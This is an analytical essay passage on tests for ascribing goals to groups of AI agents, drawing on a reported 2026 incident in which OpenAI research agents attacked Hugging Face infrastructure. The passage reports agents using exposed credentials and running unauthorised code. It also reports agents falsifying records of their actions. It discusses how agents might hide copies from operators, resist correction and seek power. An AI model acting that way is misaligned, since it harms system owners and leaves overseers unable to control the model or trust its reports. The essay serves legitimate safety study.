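There is little evidence for the consistency test, because the board had no procedure for choosing on everyone's behalf. In one of the few group choices on record, an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. The agent that objected had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials. Its actions could fit a stable ranking that places manipulating a person below breaking into a server. To show that the group was inconsistent, an observer would need a second case in which it faced the same options and chose differently.

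The adaptation test applies to several events that changed the agents' situation. OpenAI rebuilt the software service on 5 and 6 July, which erased an earlier message board, and agents had built a new one by 8 July. The agents' training explains this better than a group recovering from a setback, because the new board was built by new copies that couldn't read the old messages but had been trained while an earlier board was in use. The rush to Hugging Face also doesn't help us choose between the three descriptions, because all of them predict it.

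An experimenter could test which description fits by privately telling one agent that its flag would pass, and that warning the others would put its own pass at risk. An agent that only wanted to pass would submit the flag and leave, while one that had taken on the group's goal would warn the others. An agent with a mild tendency to help would probably warn them only if the risk was small, so the experimenter would have to vary the risk.

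Nobody could run the causal abstraction test, because it requires repeated interventions on the group and OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident. Treating the group as a single decision-maker might still let us predict roughly where most of the effort went, but not the duplicated work or the ignored requests. Watson's criterion requires short-term losses that bring members larger gains later. The group doesn't clearly meet it, because the sacrifices did not lead to better scores.

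OpenAI later tested one relevant intervention, running a model in ExploitGym with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. It reports that this can reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the result doesn't show how a group of such agents would behave once they had found one another.

### How the investigators inferred motives

Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes as it reasons through a task. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, as well as the messages on the board. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could compare what an agent told the others with its reasoning at the time. For 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages, they found the exact action that had produced the message.

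Still, a chain of thought is evidence of a motive, not proof. An agent that wrote about helping the collective might have been repeating the board's language. Agents also falsified some records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious test, and the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning.

The bigger problem is that the investigators delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Three people could not get through so much text in six days. These analysis agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that they may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". This is the most worrying bias for someone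 looking for a group goal, because it would make the group seem more unified than it was. The investigators did not have time to check in detail the labels behind the table of reasons.

People can make the same kind of mistake. The "PHASEONE" in the coordinator's name came from the name of the agent's task, but until their third visit the investigators thought it referred to a phase of some collective project.

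### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. None asked how the behaviour arose in training, which an observer would need to know to separate shared training from the other explanations. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions.

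Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says that much of the commentary was about the investigation's short time on site and narrow scope. Readers made similar complaints on the online forum LessWrong, below a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One objected to using a model that had taken part in the attack to analyse it. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Others pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice with more data, and that the report was much better than the company's own account alone.

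The extra visits made a difference, because the first 285 or so transcripts contained only about 30% of the attack-related activity. Even after the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination had been.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, raises a different objection. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf argues that the models have no autonomy or intent, and that OpenAI benefits from suggesting otherwise because this shifts responsibility away from the company. This is a good reason not to treat a group goal as an excuse. But using a group goal only to predict what the agents will do doesn't make OpenAI any less responsible. If a company could have predicted what its agents would do together, it has, if anything, less of an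 excuse for not stopping them.

Khlaaf also thinks outsiders should get more access. In AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, she points out that outsiders can already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR proposed that investigators of serious incidents should ask what "motives" drove the agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To answer that for a group of agents, investigators would need to rerun the model and change what its copies know about one another.

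## Which tests predict behaviour that matters for safety

Finding out whether a group of AI agents has a goal is most useful if the answer helps us foresee harm. Someone responsible for such a group needs to know whether it will:

- work around obstacles and corrections, including attempts to stop it;
- gather resources, such as money, computing power or access to other systems;
- pursue the same end in new settings;
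- continue after some of its members are removed.

A group that does none of these is easy to stop, but one that does all four could keep causing harm even after people notice the problem and try to intervene.

Seeing a system get past an obstacle is not enough to justify ascribing a goal to it, because this can happen without a shared goal. Oil flows around a blockade because each exporter seeks a profit, and a bacterial population becomes resistant to a drug because the resistant bacteria multiply. Ascribing a goal helps with safety if it gives us a reason to expect such behaviour before it happens.

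### What follows from passing each test

If a goal passes the prediction test in many different contexts, we have some reason to expect the system to pursue it in new ones. The goal also implies that the system will get past an obstacle if it can find a way. But this argument is weak if the system has never met an obstacle. The robot in the empty field, for example, might simply have been heading north. Similarly, we can't learn much from the test about whether the system will gather resources, or how it will respond to losing members, unless the record includes chances to gather resources or cases in which members were lost.

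The adaptation test predicts how a system will respond to obstacles more directly than how it will respond to correction. Both change the effects of the system's actions, but passing the test doesn't by itself imply that the system will resist correction. Suppose an agent keeps copying files that it shouldn't, and its operators start deleting the copies. If it was copying them only to finish a task sooner, it will probably stop. If its goal was for the copies to survive, it has a reason to hide them. The agent adapts in both cases, so the operators need to know its goal to predict whether it will resist.

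Consistent choices alone imply none of the four behaviours. For example, a club could consistently prefer to spend all its money and disband. Consistency still matters for safety because the best-known argument that AI systems will seek resources starts from a system with a stable ranking of outcomes.

The causal abstraction test can show how a system will behave after losing members only if the interventions include removing them. If a one-agent model still gives the right answers after an experimenter removes members, we can use it to predict what the rest will do. An actor-critic program, for example, counts as one agent with an incentive to influence its users, yet it would stop learning if someone deleted the critic.

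### Why most goals make resources useful

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that AI agents with different goals would find many of the same things useful, just as money is useful both to someone who wants to cure a disease and to someone who wants to build a stadium. Whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will usually get more of it by staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping its options open. It also has a reason to resist having its goal changed, because an agent that wants more paperclips can expect fewer of them if someone makes it want something else.

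We could expect an agent to keep its options open even if we know nothing about its goal. Suppose it can either take one outcome now or wait and choose between two others, and each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite. The chance that it will prefer to wait is then 2/3. If waiting kept nine of ten outcomes open, the chance would be 9/10.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the argument that they will, but also proves that power can't rank every pair of options. If one option lets an agent choose between outcomes A and B, and another lets it choose between C and D, neither gives it more power, and we can't predict which it will take without knowing its goal. The argument predicts more about agents that could gain almost complete control, because they could then get nearly anything they might want.

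Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that AI agents will want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

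Thorstad accepts that training can produce flawed goals. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such examples depend on very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. Its answer is weak evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a task. During the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code and then ran it anyway.

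The distinction between usefulness and pursuit is sound, and it matters even more for distributed systems, which may not meet the argument's other premises. One premise is that the agent ranks outcomes the same way throughout, which is false of the club whose votes on paintings A, B and C form a cycle. Suppose the club can take A now, or wait and vote between B and C. If the members vote honestly, B will win the later vote, so they are choosing between A and B, and a majority prefers A. The same happens if they can take B or C now. The club therefore never waits, whereas a single agent with unknown tastes would wait two times out of three.

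The system must also look ahead. Bacteria don't, so they can lose their resistance between treatments even if the drug is sure to return. The resources must also be available for the system's goal. If oil exporters grow rich, they spend the money on their own aims rather than on any aim of the market. A group of AI agents could meet all these premises if it shared one ranking of outcomes, planned together and pooled its money and computing power. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect resource-gathering from a closely organised group of agents than from a market.

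### Whether a model's errors follow a goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how consistent AI models are when they fail. A model might make the same mistake every time, as if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or a different mistake each time. To distinguish these, they usually ran the same model on the same question at least 30 times. They then split its error into two parts:

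error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = total variance / total error.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much the answers differ from their own average. Suppose four AI systems are each asked four times to set a room to 20°:

| Temperatures set | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, 22, 22, 22 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
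| 20, 24, 20, 24 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 18, 22, 18, 22 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 19, 21, 19, 21 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first system behaves as if it wanted the room at 22°. The third system's errors are just as large each time, but no single target temperature explains its choices.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which reason at length before answering. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how the model would behave in situations relevant to AI risk. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probability the model gave each answer. Two other versions gave similar results.

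Hägele and colleagues found that, in every setting, error incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, although accuracy was about the same, which suggests the pattern isn't only due to harder questions taking longer. In one example, Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked a question about being disconnected and gave a different answer almost every time.

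Model size had a more mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest ones, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the data were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

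Their result on combining answers matters most for groups. When they averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Suppose four copies of the second system in the table set the temperature by averaging their independent choices. The variance would fall from 4 to 1, and the error incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. A group can therefore pursue a mistaken end more consistently than any of its members. This would not happen if the members copied one another's random errors. Averaging is also rarely possible when each action has lasting effects.

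### What the critics dispute

Critics object that "incoherence" is a misleading name. The last system in the table makes the smallest errors but has the highest possible score. A highly capable AI that nearly always achieved a harmful aim could also score 1 if its rare failures varied. Hägele and colleagues say explicitly in their revised summary that they measure what errors are like, not how often they occur.

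Critics also complained that the paper overstated the effect of model size, since larger models were often at least as consistent as smaller ones. The revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent and calls the effect of longer tasks the most robust finding.

Critics also object that the smaller networks that imitated an optimizer missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias is not a sign that they had a different goal. These critics therefore doubt that such experiments reveal anything about a superintelligent system. One of the paper's authors replied that trends measured in small models often continue in much larger ones, and are a better guide than thought experiments.

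The critics are right that error incoherence can't rule out a hidden goal, because a model that behaved well during tests so that it could pursue another aim later would make few errors to analyse. Hägele and colleagues accept that their method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can show about hidden aims. They also warn that a mistake in the training target could come to dominate the errors of more capable models, which would achieve the wrong goal more reliably. The result on longer tasks does weaken the forecast that an AI will repeat the same unintended behaviour throughout a long task, but it doesn't imply that the behaviour will be harmless.

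### A survey that included organisations

The paper builds on a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors. One group of people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. In every category, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

This is evidence about how people see organisations rather than how organisations behave. The choice of organisations could also have produced the pattern. Suppose an organisation becomes well known only if it is clever or well coordinated. Any well-known organisation that isn't clever must then be well coordinated, so the two qualities will seem opposed among well-known organisations even if they are unrelated in general.

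Critics add that the survey's idea of coherence confused having a simple goal with not working against oneself. A thermostat seems coherent because it does only one thing. A large company does thousands of things, some of which conflict, yet it can change the world far more. A low coherence rating is therefore no reason to expect an organisation to be weak or easy to correct.

### Separating effort from ability

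When a system fails to achieve a goal, it might lack the ability or it might not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the ratio

(actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result).

A ratio of 1 means a model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give an average of 15 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, the ratio is 0.5.

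Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's abilities by testing it on parts of the task separately. For instance, they measured how well it could estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat any number of times. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately.

Most of the eight models tested, which Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic released between 2023 and early 2025, did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a statement that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, but it still performed well below its ability.

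The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four of the main tasks, which suggests that effort is partly a stable trait. In a further experiment, each model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down when it reached a certain height. Models with higher ratios generally rebuilt more of the tower, although the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. This is some evidence that the ratio predicts persistence after a setback, but it comes from the same blocks environment as the main tasks. Everitt and colleagues think that fully establishing the measure would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

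The ratio would be harder to interpret for a group. Ten agents might each try hard and still do badly together because none of them shares what it has learned. An investigator would have to estimate the best result the agents could achieve with the messages they can send. Otherwise, poor communication would look like lack of effort.

### Looking for a goal inside the model

Arghal and colleagues compared behaviour with what a model seems to represent internally. They had GPT-OSS-20B, the agent that went for keys it didn't need, navigate small grids. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct each grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions got only about 70% of squares right, but usually placed the agent and its target within two squares of their true positions.

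The agent's moves were the best available on the reconstructed map 82.5% of the time. About 58% of its mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. Mistakes of this kind look more like the pursuit of a goal with a false belief about the surroundings than a lack of direction. Some of the matches may be coincidences, since two of the four possible moves often bring an agent closer to its target.

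The evidence that these representations cause the behaviour is weak. Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in a single layer of the model at the positions where they had read the map, and the model's choices did not change. Its choices changed only when they replaced activity across all layers at once, at certain other positions.

Neither Arghal and colleagues nor Everitt and colleagues checked whether their measurements predicted harmful behaviour. To check this, they would have to measure several models, then put them in situations where causing harm would help with the task. If the models with higher scores caused more harm, the measure could serve as a warning. Until someone does this, a high score shows only that a model pursues the goal it was given, which is usually what its developers want.

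### Processes that persist without a goal

A group may do all four things on the list even if no test justifies ascribing a goal to it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes processes that keep going whichever agents carry out each step. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group arrives even though different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off catches up with the others.

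Critch's main example is a fictional economy in which companies automate their management. Those that don't automate fall behind, so they end up automating too. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to live, such as drinking water. In another version, companies automate engineering first, and in a third the banks automate too. All three versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever produces faster. Shutting down one company would not prevent this outcome, since another could take its place.

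Critch advises against calling such a process an agent because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. The tests support this choice. Knowing that companies that automate outcompete those that don't is enough to predict that the process will survive the loss of a member. It also suggests a remedy that we might miss if we ascribed a goal to the group. If governments everywhere made further automation unprofitable, competition would stop favouring it, whereas a group with the goal of automating would have a reason to look for a way around the new rules.

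Critics ask why companies would stop serving people if each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted. One answer is that a board might have to choose between reviewing its AI's decisions and keeping up with rivals. Every board might prefer that they all took the time to check, but a board that did so alone would lose business. Making each AI more obedient to its own board would not fix this, because the problem is the lack of agreement between boards.

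*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. If AI replaced most workers, people would have less money to influence what companies produce, and strikes would lose their force. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

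No AI has to seek power for this to happen. People might stay comfortable but lose their influence, or they might become unable to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice and coordinate to stop it. If people tried to use the state to protect their economic power, companies that gained from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to sway policy and public opinion. Each company would be protecting its own profits, so the process could resist correction even though nothing in it had the goal of disempowering anyone.

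Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, protest and change laws, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could cause upheaval long before AI had taken over most work.

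This is a good reason to doubt any single forecast of gradual decline, including Critch's stories. Forecasts that don't mention a goal can also fail when people respond to them. But Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and expects serious conflict in the process. Whether people could stop such a decline depends on whether they could agree on limits before those who profit from it became too powerful to restrain.

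### Tests and behaviours compared

In the table, "argument" means a positive result gives a reason to expect the behaviour if the stated conditions hold. "Evidence" means someone has observed the behaviour in systems of that kind. None of the evidence in the table is about a system resisting a deliberate correction by the people in charge of it.

| Test or description | Works around obstacles and corrections | Gathers resources | Pursues the same end in new settings | Continues after losing members |
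|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction test | Argument, if the record includes obstacles | Neither | Argument, if the record covers varied settings | Neither |
| Consistency test | Argument, if the system also plans ahead | Argument, if it also plans ahead and can use the resources | Neither | Neither |
| Adaptation test | Evidence, from one model that fetched a key to open a door | Argument, if resources would serve the goal | Evidence, from the same model on rotated and reflected grids | Neither |
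| Causal abstraction test | Argument, for the kinds of obstacle tested | Argument, if the one-agent model reveals an incentive | Argument, for the kinds of change tested | Argument, if the interventions include removals |
| Ratio of effort to ability | Evidence, from rebuilding a fallen tower | Neither | Argument, since models ranked similarly across tasks | Neither |
| Competition, with no goal ascribed | Evidence, from oil exports and drug resistance | Argument, if those with more resources win | Argument, if the same pressures exist there | Argument, if others can take over their roles |
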